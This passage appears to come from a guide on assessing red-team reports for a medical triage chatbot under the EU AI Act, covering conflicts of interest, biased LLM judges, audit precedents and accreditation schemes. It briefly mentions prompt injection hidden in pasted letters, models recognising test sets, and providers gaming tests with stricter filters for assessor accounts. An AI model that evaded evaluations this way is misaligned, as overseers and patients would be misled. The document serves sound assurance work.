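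The duty to report changes is broader. Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change it discovers later. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The triage assistant follows the medical device route, which has similar rules on changes. A provider that uses internal control must judge for itself whether a modification is substantial.

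If the triage provider switches to a different language model and did not plan the switch in the initial assessment, it will probably need a new assessment. Extending the assistant from adults to children changes its intended purpose. Smaller changes are harder to classify. A new sentence in the system prompt may do nothing or may undo a dosage safeguard, and the provider cannot tell which until it has tested the new version. The model's supplier may also update the model without telling the provider, so the provider would not know to report the change. Sending the model a few dozen fixed prompts every day would help the provider notice such updates.

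The definition covers only changes to the system. If somebody publishes a new attack that works on the triage assistant every time, the assistant has not changed, so Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment. It also does not require one if patients start pasting letters from their doctors into the chat and the intended purpose stays the same, even though those letters could contain hidden instructions that the original 520 prompts did not cover. A model's ability to recognise the test set is not a substantial modification either, if the model learned to do so before the first assessment.

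Other duties cover part of the gap. The provider must keep its risk management up to date, monitor the system after sale and correct it if it no longer complies. These duties should lead a careful provider to test again, but the provider still decides when to test and which prompts to use.

The notified body can be more specific, because under Annex VII a certificate may state conditions for its validity, and a medical device certificate can have conditions too. For the triage assistant, a condition could require a test run with unseen prompts every six months, after any change to the model, filters or system prompt, and within 30 days after an attack that works on similar products is published. It could also require the provider to report results for old and new prompts separately, so that six failures in 120 new prompts are not hidden in a combined failure rate of 0.9%.

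## Find out who built, ran and paid for the test

A certificate can require new tests every six months, but the people who carry them out may profit from the result. Suppose the assessor learns three more facts about the triage report. The provider's own staff chose the 52 families of dosage prompts and ran the tool. The tool's vendor also sold the provider the filter that blocks unsafe doses. And the judge uses a language model from the same company that supplied the assistant's model. None of this shows that the clean result in category A is false, but the assessor can use it to decide where to look for problems.

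### Roles that can coincide

A red-team report involves at least seven roles: building the tool, choosing the tests, running them, judging the replies, selling the fix, paying for the work and certifying the system. One company often fills several of them.

| Overlap | Bias it invites | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider chooses and runs the tests | Easy prompts, or the best of several runs | New prompts, and usage records from the model's supplier |
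| The tool's vendor sells the remedy | Alarming results before the sale and clean ones after it | Prompts from somebody with no stake in the remedy |
| The target's developer makes the judge | Mistakes that judge and target share | Human labels on replies from this target |
| The provider pays the tester and can switch to another | Leniency, to win the next contract | Repeat tests on a random sample of the tester's reports |
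| The certifier also advises the provider | Reluctance to fault its own advice | Contracts between the two from recent years |
| The provider owns the laboratory | Pressure on staff before a launch | A confidential line from staff to the regulator |

A conflict of interest usually biases results in one direction, so the assessor need not discount every finding in the report equally. The provider had no reason to invent the 26 flags in category B, because they hurt its application. The clean result in category A benefits both the provider and the filter's vendor, so it deserves a closer look.

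When a vendor sells both the test and the filter, a long list of failures helps it make the sale, and a clean report afterwards helps it show that the filter works. Even an honest vendor may produce a misleading result, because the same engineers wrote the test and the filter with the same idea of what an attack looks like. Suppose the filter cuts failures from 60 to none on the vendor's 520 prompts, but only from 12 to eight on 120 prompts written by an unconnected clinician. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the filter stopped every attack in its own test.

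Such overlaps are common. Microsoft develops PyRIT and also sells a service that filters prompts and replies. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, so a provider that uses Promptfoo to test an assistant built on an OpenAI model is now using its model supplier's tool. Both tools are open source, so an assessor can at least read the code.

### Judges related to the target

Several studies have found that language models favour their own answers or those of similar models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with human voters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

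In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They trained models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher scores to other models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a judge from another company is not necessarily independent.

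These studies mostly concern the quality of answers, so it is less clear how far the bias affects judgments about whether a dose is dangerous. For the triage assistant, the likelier problem seems to be that the judge has the same gaps in medical knowledge. If the assistant fails to account for the effect of kidney disease on a drug's safe dose, a judge with much the same training may make the same mistake. The judge would then miss the failures that the assistant is prone to, and the upper bound on the harm rate, which assumes that the judge catches 80% of failures, would be too low. Only human labels on this assistant's replies would show whether the judge catches fewer than that.

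### Independence rules and their gaps

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its senior managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. Article 31 also prohibits any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. A notified body therefore cannot advise the triage provider on how to repair its dosage safeguards and then certify the repair.

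The European Union's amending regulation left these rules unchanged. However, the authorities need only have checked that medical device bodies assessing AI in the interim comply with paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11. The authorities need not have checked compliance with paragraph 6, on documented procedures for impartiality, although medical device law has similar rules.

Article 31 does not stop a provider from choosing its notified body and paying the fees.

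*Article 33*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers work that a notified body passes to a subcontractor or subsidiary. The subcontractor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body takes full responsibility for the work. The notified body must inform the authority that designated it and keep the relevant records available for five years after the subcontract ends. The provider must agree to the subcontracting, so it could block a testing firm known for finding faults.

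Neither article covers the testing tool itself. If the notified body hired the filter's vendor to test the triage assistant, Article 33 would apply, and the vendor would probably fail the independence requirements because it had helped to build the system. If the notified body's own staff ran the vendor's tool instead, there would be no subcontractor, so Article 33 would not apply. The vendor's attacks and judge would still affect the result, but neither article requires anyone to ask what else the vendor sells. Article 33 also does not apply when the notified body reads a report that the provider made with its own tool, because the provider is supplying evidence about its own product, which the Act allows for.

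The best protection is the assessor's own competence. Paragraph 11 of Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough expertise to evaluate work that others do on its behalf, and permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI. An assessor who can read the tool's code, replace the judge and write new attacks depends much less on whoever built it than one who can only run it with the default settings and so leaves most of the important decisions to the vendor.

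If a notified body seems to lack that competence or independence, the Commission must investigate where necessary, according to the *Article 37* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation if the member state fails to act. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and there are few visible signs that a notified body is accepting weak reports until a patient is harmed.

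### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own examiner comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

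The study covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

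| Result in the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported about one violation for every three that the back-checks found. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the result.

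Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the average drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

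Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, however, which suggests that the pay change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors, and that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period.

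In Europe, the provider of a medical AI system still picks and pays the notified body, which is the arrangement that the experiment replaced. Systems that the AI Office supervises may be a narrow exception, because the Commission's role in the assessment could take the choice of assessor away from the provider.

A notified body could adopt back-checks without any change in the law. Suppose it repeats the tests behind a random one in five of the reports that a testing laboratory submits. If the laboratory has falsified one report, the body has a 20% chance of checking it, and if the laboratory has falsified 15, the body has a 96% chance of checking at least one. But a mismatch would prove less than it does with a chimney, because two red-team runs can produce different results even when both are done honestly.

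Dishonest reporting, even if unlikely, can matter more than the number of prompts. Let s be the chance that a provider would replace any bad result with a clean one, and let c₁ and c₀ be the chances of an honest clean run from an unacceptable and an acceptable system. The likelihood ratio for a clean report is then

[c₁ + s(1 − c₁)] / [c₀ + s(1 − c₀)]

In the earlier example of 520 independent prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, c₁ is about 0.5% and c₀ about 7.4%. A clean result lowered the assessor's probability that the system was unacceptable from 50% to 7%. If s is 1%, that probability should fall only to 16%, and if s is 10%, only to 39%.

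### The PIP breast implants

A notified body has already failed in this way with a medical device. The French company PIP made silicone breast implants, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 inspections between October 1997 and January 2010.

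After PIP became insolvent, patients sought damages from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and once there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

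The French courts had to decide whether PIP had given such warning signs. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that judgment. By 2021 the Aix court had reached the opposite conclusion in another PIP case, with 13,456 admissible claimants. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), PIP's records would have shown over several years that it was buying far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. That discrepancy should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed how PIP hid its home-made gel during the annual audits.

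The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court, criticises the auditors even more strongly. They had seen purchase orders for less of the authorised gel than PIP needed, and in 2004 PIP bought none. They had also recorded serious and repeated departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling. The auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French subcontractor, which played down these problems, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings, from January and June 2024, on a certifier's liability for failing to make unannounced inspections.

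TÜV Rheinland relied on what PIP chose to show it, on dates that PIP knew. A rule against designing or selling the product would not have prevented this failure, because TÜV Rheinland did not make implants. The provider of an AI system could similarly switch on a stricter filter whenever the notified body's test account connects. To catch this, the assessor can send some prompts through an ordinary patient account, without notice, and compare the replies. The supplier's usage records can serve the same purpose as PIP's gel purchases, since they show whether the provider ran the test more often than it reported.

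After the PIP scandal, EU medical device law made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the TÜV companies' trade association (TÜV-Verband), warns that a planned reform would largely abolish them. The association's members sell audits, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the PIP case supports its argument.

### The case for testing by the provider

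The provider should test too, because it knows where the triage assistant keeps its dosage table, which filter has failed before and what changed last week. It can run the tool overnight on every new version and repair a fault before it affects a patient. An outside laboratory might need weeks to sign a contract and connect to a realistic patient database, and by then the provider may have replaced the version the laboratory was hired to test.

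An independent assessor is also of little use without access to the system. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal enough for meaningful assurance. An outsider who can only chat with the assistant would learn less about category B than the provider's own database engineer would.

US law on children's products offers a compromise. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires third-party testing for hazards such as lead, but allows a manufacturer's own laboratory to do the work if the Consumer Product Safety Commission approves it. The Commission must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures to:

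- protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else with an interest;
- notify the Commission immediately of any attempt to hide or influence results;
- let staff report allegations of undue influence to the Commission in confidence.

The Commission calls these laboratories "firewalled". They need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, as independent ones do. In 2009 the Commission approved laboratories owned by the toymaker Mattel, although Mattel's recalls over lead paint had helped bring about the law.

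A firewall works best when there are few testing decisions for the manufacturer to influence. For lead in paint, the law sets the limit, the Commission specifies how to measure it, and another laboratory can test the same toy. In the triage report, the provider chose the attacks, the definition of a failure and the judge. A manager could weaken such a test months beforehand by asking for "realistic" prompts, and laboratory staff might not recognise this as undue influence. A provider-owned laboratory would therefore also need someone outside the company to approve the test plan.

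### NVIDIA's laboratory and outside auditors

A company with a stake in the result can already be accredited to inspect AI. On 22 June 2026, ANAB (2026), a US accreditation body, announced that it had accredited the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. The lab evaluates robots and other physical systems from companies that build with Halos, NVIDIA's safety hardware and software. ANAB describes the accreditation as independent verification that the inspection programme is competent, consistent and impartial.

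NVIDIA is inspecting its customers' products, so its interest differs from that of a provider that tests its own. But it supplies parts of what it inspects, and earns more if those customers succeed. It could also find it awkward to blame a fault on Halos itself.

NVIDIA's laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. The 2012 edition has separate categories for bodies that are fully independent of the products they inspect and for those with links to the products, which need safeguards instead. ANAB's announcement does not give the laboratory's category, so an assessor should look that up first. The accreditation gives no extra standing to a report from garak, even though NVIDIA also develops that tool.

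Brundage and colleagues would regulate the relationship between tester and developer more tightly. Their proposals concern the most advanced AI developers, but most would also suit a medical provider. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

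Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and consider the top two unachievable for now. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits.

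For now, developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. If a developer also chooses and pays the assessor, the arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat before the experiment.

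### Using an interested party's report

An assessor seldom has the option of a report from somebody with no interest at all. A signed declaration from the provider would at least show which interests are present:

| Disclosure | Answer for the triage report | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the tool, and what else do they sell? | A vendor that also sold the dosage filter | Test the filter with prompts from an unconnected clinician |
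| Who chose the prompts and ran the tool? | The provider's staff | Draw new prompts, and send some through an ordinary account |
| Who developed the judge's model? | The supplier of the assistant's model | Score the stored replies with another judge and a clinician |
| Who paid, and did any payment depend on the result? | The provider; no answer yet on conditions | Ask for the contracts |
| How many runs took place, including abandoned ones? | No answer yet | Compare the answer with the supplier's usage records |
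| Who could change or delay the report? | No answer yet | Interview the person who signed it, without managers present |
| Has the tester worked for the provider in recent years, or the reverse? | No answer yet | Replace the tester for the repeat run if the ties are close |

Disclosure alone changes little. Everybody in Gujarat knew who paid the auditors, and the audits were still unreliable. The assessor also has to make checks that the provider cannot predict. In category A, a clinician could read a random 104 of the 520 replies (one in five, as in the experiment), which would take less than nine hours at five minutes a reply. If the judge had missed five dangerous doses, the clinician would have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one.

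The provider should hand over the full log before it learns which replies the clinician will read. If the clinician finds a dangerous dose, the assessor should have all 520 replies read, preferably at the provider's expense but by somebody the notified body chooses.

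## Choose what to accredit: the laboratory, the tool or the run

An assessor who takes nothing on trust has to check the supplier's usage records, write new prompts, have a clinician read the replies, and repeat all of this for each provider. Accreditation is meant to reduce this work by having an outside body check a laboratory's competence.

Accreditation lets a certifier in Spain use a Korean laboratory's pressure test of a water pipe without ever having visited the laboratory. The laboratory followed a published method, its gauges agree with a national reference, and an accreditation body has watched its staff carry out the test. The certifier still reads the report, but one examination of the laboratory every year or two serves everybody who uses its reports.

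The accreditation body vouches for the laboratory's competence, not for the pipe, which may burst in a properly run test. If an accredited laboratory had tested the triage assistant, the assessor would know more about the quality of the test, but would still have to read the result and decide whether it was good enough.

Accreditation for automated red teaming could cover the laboratory, the tool together with the people who run it, or each individual run. All three approaches already work in other industries.

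### ISO/IEC 17025 for a red-team laboratory

The usual standard for accrediting laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. ISO/IEC (2017) describe its subject as the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories, whatever their size. A red-team laboratory could meet some of its requirements today:

| Requirement | What the laboratory could show now | What it could not yet show |
|---|---|---|
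| Impartiality | A list of its conflicts of interest and how it limits them | That its choice of attacks is free of bias |
| Competence | Training records and supervised test runs | A recognised qualification in red teaming |
| Method validation | Detection rates on assistants with planted faults | That it finds natural faults equally well |
| Traceability | A link from each figure back to the log | An agreed reference for what counts as unsafe |
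| Uncertainty | Intervals for sampling and for the judge's errors | The uncertainty that comes from the choice of attacks |
| Technical records | Complete logs and configurations | What the owner of a hosted model changed |
| Software control | Fixed versions, restricted access and checks after updates | Control over a hosted attacker model or judge |
| Proficiency testing | Informal comparisons with other laboratories | Regular results from tests with known answers |
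| Report content | The target, method, dates, results and signatory | An agreed rule for turning a rate into a pass |

*Overview of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Standard*, a lecture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that a laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality and eliminate or minimise those it finds. The standard does not require a laboratory to be independent of the manufacturer, so a manufacturer-owned laboratory can qualify.

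Competence depends partly on the supply of skilled people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a UK government policy paper, reports that testing and auditing firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills and rely on in-house training. For the triage assistant, a laboratory would need people who understand attacks on language models and people who understand doses, so a certificate in only one of these would not be enough.

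Traceability is harder. A pressure gauge is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a national reference, with a known uncertainty at each step. No institute keeps a reference for unsafe dosage advice. When measurements can't be traced to physical units, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts other suitable references. A public body could maintain a set of replies labelled by several pharmacists, and laboratories could calibrate their judges on it. The pharmacists would sometimes disagree, which would add to the uncertainty but not make the set useless.

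Hosted models complicate both software control and the scope of accreditation. The IAEA lecture advises laboratories to list in their scope only activities they carry out with their own resources. If a laboratory rents its judge model from another company, an accreditation body could regard the model as equipment or as an outside service. Either way, the laboratory has to control the model, which is difficult if the company can update it without notice.

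Cybersecurity laboratories have already faced several of these problems. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes an accredited laboratory in Tunisia that tests connected products. An assessment found that the laboratory did not consistently mark the revision status of its documents and had no plan for taking part in proficiency tests. Some clients were in effect declaring their own compliance by filling in checklists.

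The laboratory then introduced clearer rules for reaching a verdict and tied each verdict to its evidence. In one product assessment with 41 applicable groups of tests, 37 verdicts changed from inconclusive to pass between the draft and the final review. The paper presents this as a reduction in ambiguity and does not claim that it would happen elsewhere. Clear rules are an improvement, but an assessor might reasonably be concerned about the timing, because rules written after seeing the first verdicts can also be a way to obtain passes.

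### Who chooses the pass mark

In ISO/IEC 17025, a decision rule describes how a laboratory takes uncertainty into account when it states that a product conforms. Suppose the limit for category A is a harm rate of 1%. The triage assistant passes if the rule compares the limit with the observed rate, which is 0%, but fails if the rule uses the upper bound, which is just over 1% after adjusting for the prompt families and the judge's misses.

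Two accredited laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same log without either making a mistake. Unless the test standard includes the rule, the laboratory agrees it with its customer, here the provider, which has a reason to prefer the first rule. So the notified body should either approve the rule before the run or ignore the laboratory's "PASS" and apply its own rule to the figures.

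### Proficiency testing

In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several laboratories the same or similar items and scores the results against criteria set in advance. For numerical results, a common score is

Eₙ = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, U is its stated uncertainty, X is the reference value and V is the uncertainty of that value. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose a laboratory reports an attack success rate of 5%, give or take 1.9 percentage points, for an assistant whose reference rate is 8%, give or take one point. Its score is −1.4, so it fails. If it had stated an uncertainty of four points, the same result would have scored −0.7 and passed. The organiser therefore also has to limit the uncertainty a laboratory may claim.

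The score cannot be calculated for pass/fail verdicts, because there are no numbers to subtract. The Tunisian laboratory nevertheless had a procedure that applied it to them.

Planted faults would make a better proficiency test for red teaming. The organiser could send each laboratory ten faulty assistants and ten sound ones, and require it to find at least eight of the faults with no more than one false alarm. If we ignore false alarms, a laboratory with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass 93% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would pass 17% of the time. Using more assistants would separate good laboratories from poor ones more reliably, but somebody has to build them, and the laboratories must not learn which faults to expect.

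No regular programme of this kind seems to exist for red-team laboratories. The governments' joint testing exercises compared methods but did not pass or fail the participants.

### Scope and mutual recognition

Every accreditation has a scope, a list of the tests for which the accreditation body found the laboratory competent. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025), from the UK's national accreditation body, gives the scope for a laboratory at the accounting firm KPMG. The laboratory is accredited to test the security of IT products and systems under the requirements of a National Cyber Security Centre scheme, including at customers' premises that meet the scheme's conditions. If KPMG tested the triage assistant for dangerous doses, that work would fall outside the scope, so the accreditation would not be evidence of its quality.

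A useful scope for category A might be "medical chatbots, unsafe dosage advice, English text, in-house method, version 3". This would exclude tests in Polish and all of category B. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use its own method if it validates it, so a laboratory could be accredited even though there is no published red-team standard. The accreditation body would then have to decide what counts as adequate validation.

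Laboratories can use their accreditation abroad because accreditation bodies examine one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Two international associations used to run these agreements, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council, a single successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has been in full operation since 1 January 2026, and existing accreditations remain valid. ILAC states that one arrangement will cover what the two earlier ones did.

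Acceptance "everywhere" has limits in practice. The arrangement covers the competence of laboratories, so a regulator may still reject a report that doesn't address what it needs to know. The arrangement also works best when laboratories share a method. The Spanish certifier can use the Korean report because both countries measure burst pressure the same way. Two red-team laboratories with equally valid accreditations could use different in-house methods and report 0% and 5% for the same assistant.

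### The laboratory model in electrical testing

US employers need independent certification for much of the electrical equipment they use at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) leaves the testing to private companies, such as UL and Intertek, which it recognises as nationally recognised testing laboratories. Each recognition covers specific sites and test standards and lasts five years, during which OSHA audits the laboratory.

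These laboratories do more than ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a testing laboratory. They must be completely independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the equipment. They also certify products, license a mark and visit factories to check that new units still match the sample. The red-team equivalent of a factory visit would check whether the triage assistant that patients use is still the version the laboratory tested.

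The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory, so the incentive that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat remains, although the laboratory has its five-year recognition to lose. Laboratories are also limited to certifying what a standard covers. When hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, UL had not certified any complete hoverboard because no standard for one existed, but a part such as the charger could carry a genuine mark. UL published requirements for the whole electrical system early in 2016. A mark for the triage assistant's underlying language model could mislead buyers in the same way if nobody had tested the assistant itself.

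### The tool and its operator in payment-card scanning

The closest precedent for using an automated report as compliance evidence comes from the payment-card industry. Its security standard requires many merchants to have their internet-facing systems scanned for known weaknesses at least every three months. The scan counts only if an approved scanning vendor runs it.

The industry's Security Standards Council examines the vendor's tool and staff together. Each year the vendor runs its scanning service against a test network that the Council has set up, and reports what it finds. Its employees are trained and take an exam. Examining both tool and staff would suit red teaming well, since the operator's choice of judge and instructions also affects the result.

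A merchant passes if the scan finds no weakness that scores 4.0 or more on a public ten-point severity scale, with some exceptions. Certain faults cause an automatic failure. If the merchant believes a finding is a false alarm, it can submit evidence, and the vendor's staff decide. A pass satisfies only the scanning requirement. The standard also requires a penetration test at least once a year, in which skilled people try to break in.

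Rahaman, Wang and Yao examined this system in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). They built an online shop with 35 known faults that they could switch on and off, and bought scans of it from six commercial services. None fully followed the Council's scanning guidelines, and shops with serious faults still received certificates. The annual examination of vendors evidently did not ensure that their everyday scans were good enough. One plausible reason is that vendors compete for customers who want to pass. A merchant can also leave a system out of the scan by failing to declare it.

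A red-team version of the annual examination could use hidden copies of several assistants in place of the test network. The organiser could also buy ordinary tests under another name, as Rahaman and colleagues did, to prevent vendors from preparing specially for the examination. But the pass mark would be much more arbitrary than in the card industry, which has a public catalogue of known weaknesses and a common scale of severity, because nobody has agreed on a comparable catalogue of the ways a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice.

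### The run in cryptographic algorithm validation

NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program checks whether software or hardware carries out an approved algorithm correctly. A vendor's laboratory first tells NIST's server which algorithms and options the product supports, and the server generates test inputs to match. The laboratory runs the product on these inputs and returns the outputs for the server to check. If the outputs are correct, NIST publishes a certificate that identifies the product's version and the environment in which it ran.

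Only accredited laboratories can submit results for a certificate, but vendors can have their own laboratories accredited for this work. The vendor can do little to influence the result because the server selects the inputs and holds the correct answers. A new version, or the same version in a new environment, needs its own test.

The certificate is narrow, because a product can encrypt correctly and still store its keys insecurely or leak them through small differences in timing. Random inputs can also miss a fault that appears only once in several billion calculations, just as 520 clean replies cannot rule out a rare dangerous dose. The server cannot verify which program produced the outputs, so the laboratory has to make sure that they came from the product.

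A similar server for medical assistants could draw new dosage prompts for every run, score the replies itself and sign the result. If it also published every attempt, the provider couldn't choose easy families or submit only the best of three runs.

The difficulty is scoring. An encryption algorithm such as AES has exactly one correct output for a given key and message, and the server can calculate it. But a question about a child's fever has many acceptable answers, so the server would need a judge. The judge would miss some bad answers and flag some good ones, and a central judge would make the same mistakes on every product. The provider could also connect a more cautious version of the assistant than the one its patients use.

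| | Laboratory | Tool and operator | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working example | US nationally recognised testing laboratories | Approved scanning vendors | Cryptographic algorithm validation |
| What the scheme examines | Staff, methods, records and independence | The scanning service and the staff who run it | The outputs of one version of a product |
| How often | Five-year recognition, with audits | Every year | For every new version or environment |
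| What a pass means | The laboratory may test and certify to the listed standards | The vendor's scans count as compliance evidence | The product gave correct outputs for the test inputs |
| Main weakness | Hazards that the standard omits | Poor everyday scans and undeclared systems | Faults outside the algorithm, and very rare ones |

The models can be combined. NIST already uses a central server with accredited laboratories. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF Announces New Investment to Expand Conformance Services* (2025) describes a plan to let accredited laboratories use the foundation's tests for online login systems, alongside its existing self-certification. A study for Ofcom on accrediting technology describes other combinations, such as verified self-assessment with formal third-party accreditation.

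For the triage assistant, an accredited laboratory could run a tool that had passed a yearly test on planted faults. The laboratory would check which version of the assistant was connected, and a public server would supply some of the prompts to limit the laboratory's freedom to choose easy ones. This would be expensive for one product but more reasonable if dozens of medical assistants used the same server.

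### Schemes for AI testers

Singapore has gone furthest towards accrediting firms that test AI applications. In May, its Economic Development Board reported that businesses struggled to identify capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what made a tester qualified (EDB, 2026). The AI Tester Accreditation Programme opened on 14 October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the programme's first five firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

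The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, runs the scheme. According to its page, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the scheme is for companies that offer a testing service, not just a testing product. The foundation checks the specific services a firm claims to provide against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

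According to the same page, accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. It covers a defined set of risks at the time of the test, not later changes or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. An assessor who receives a triage report from one of the five firms should therefore ask for its documented scope and check whether that scope includes medical advice.

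The published criteria omit impartiality, which is one of the first requirements in ISO/IEC 17025. The AI Verify Foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it helps build the market it supervises. Accreditation under this programme does not carry mutual recognition abroad, because Singapore's member of the global recognition arrangement is SAC, not the foundation. The programme is still an improvement on a market in which any firm could call itself an AI tester.

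CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, launched two accreditations in 2026 that are easy to confuse. The July accreditation covers penetration testers who use AI in their own work. Simpson (2026) describes a new section on responsible AI use in CREST's requirements for all service providers, and an annex on AI in its penetration testing standard. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that the module is optional and that CREST can enforce it through its complaints and discipline process. Nobody held the accreditation at launch, but CREST expected the first within a month.

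The August accreditation, for testing AI systems themselves, matters more for the triage report. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The tests must consider the whole system, including its instructions, data sources, memory and connected software. That suits category B better than category A, which is less clearly a security question. CREST developed the standard with its members, who know the work well but are also the firms it will assess.

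The British standards body and certifier BSI sells assessments of AI products. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported new schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes independent testing of customer-adapted models against defined and measurable criteria. This assessment tests the customer's system, whereas the Singapore and CREST schemes examine the tester.

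BSI lists three accreditations to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose this service. Those accreditations concern how a company manages AI, and do not show that an accreditation body has examined BSI's tests of language models. BSI is also accredited to assess biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, but that accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by physical or behavioural traits, not a triage assistant that works from typed symptoms.

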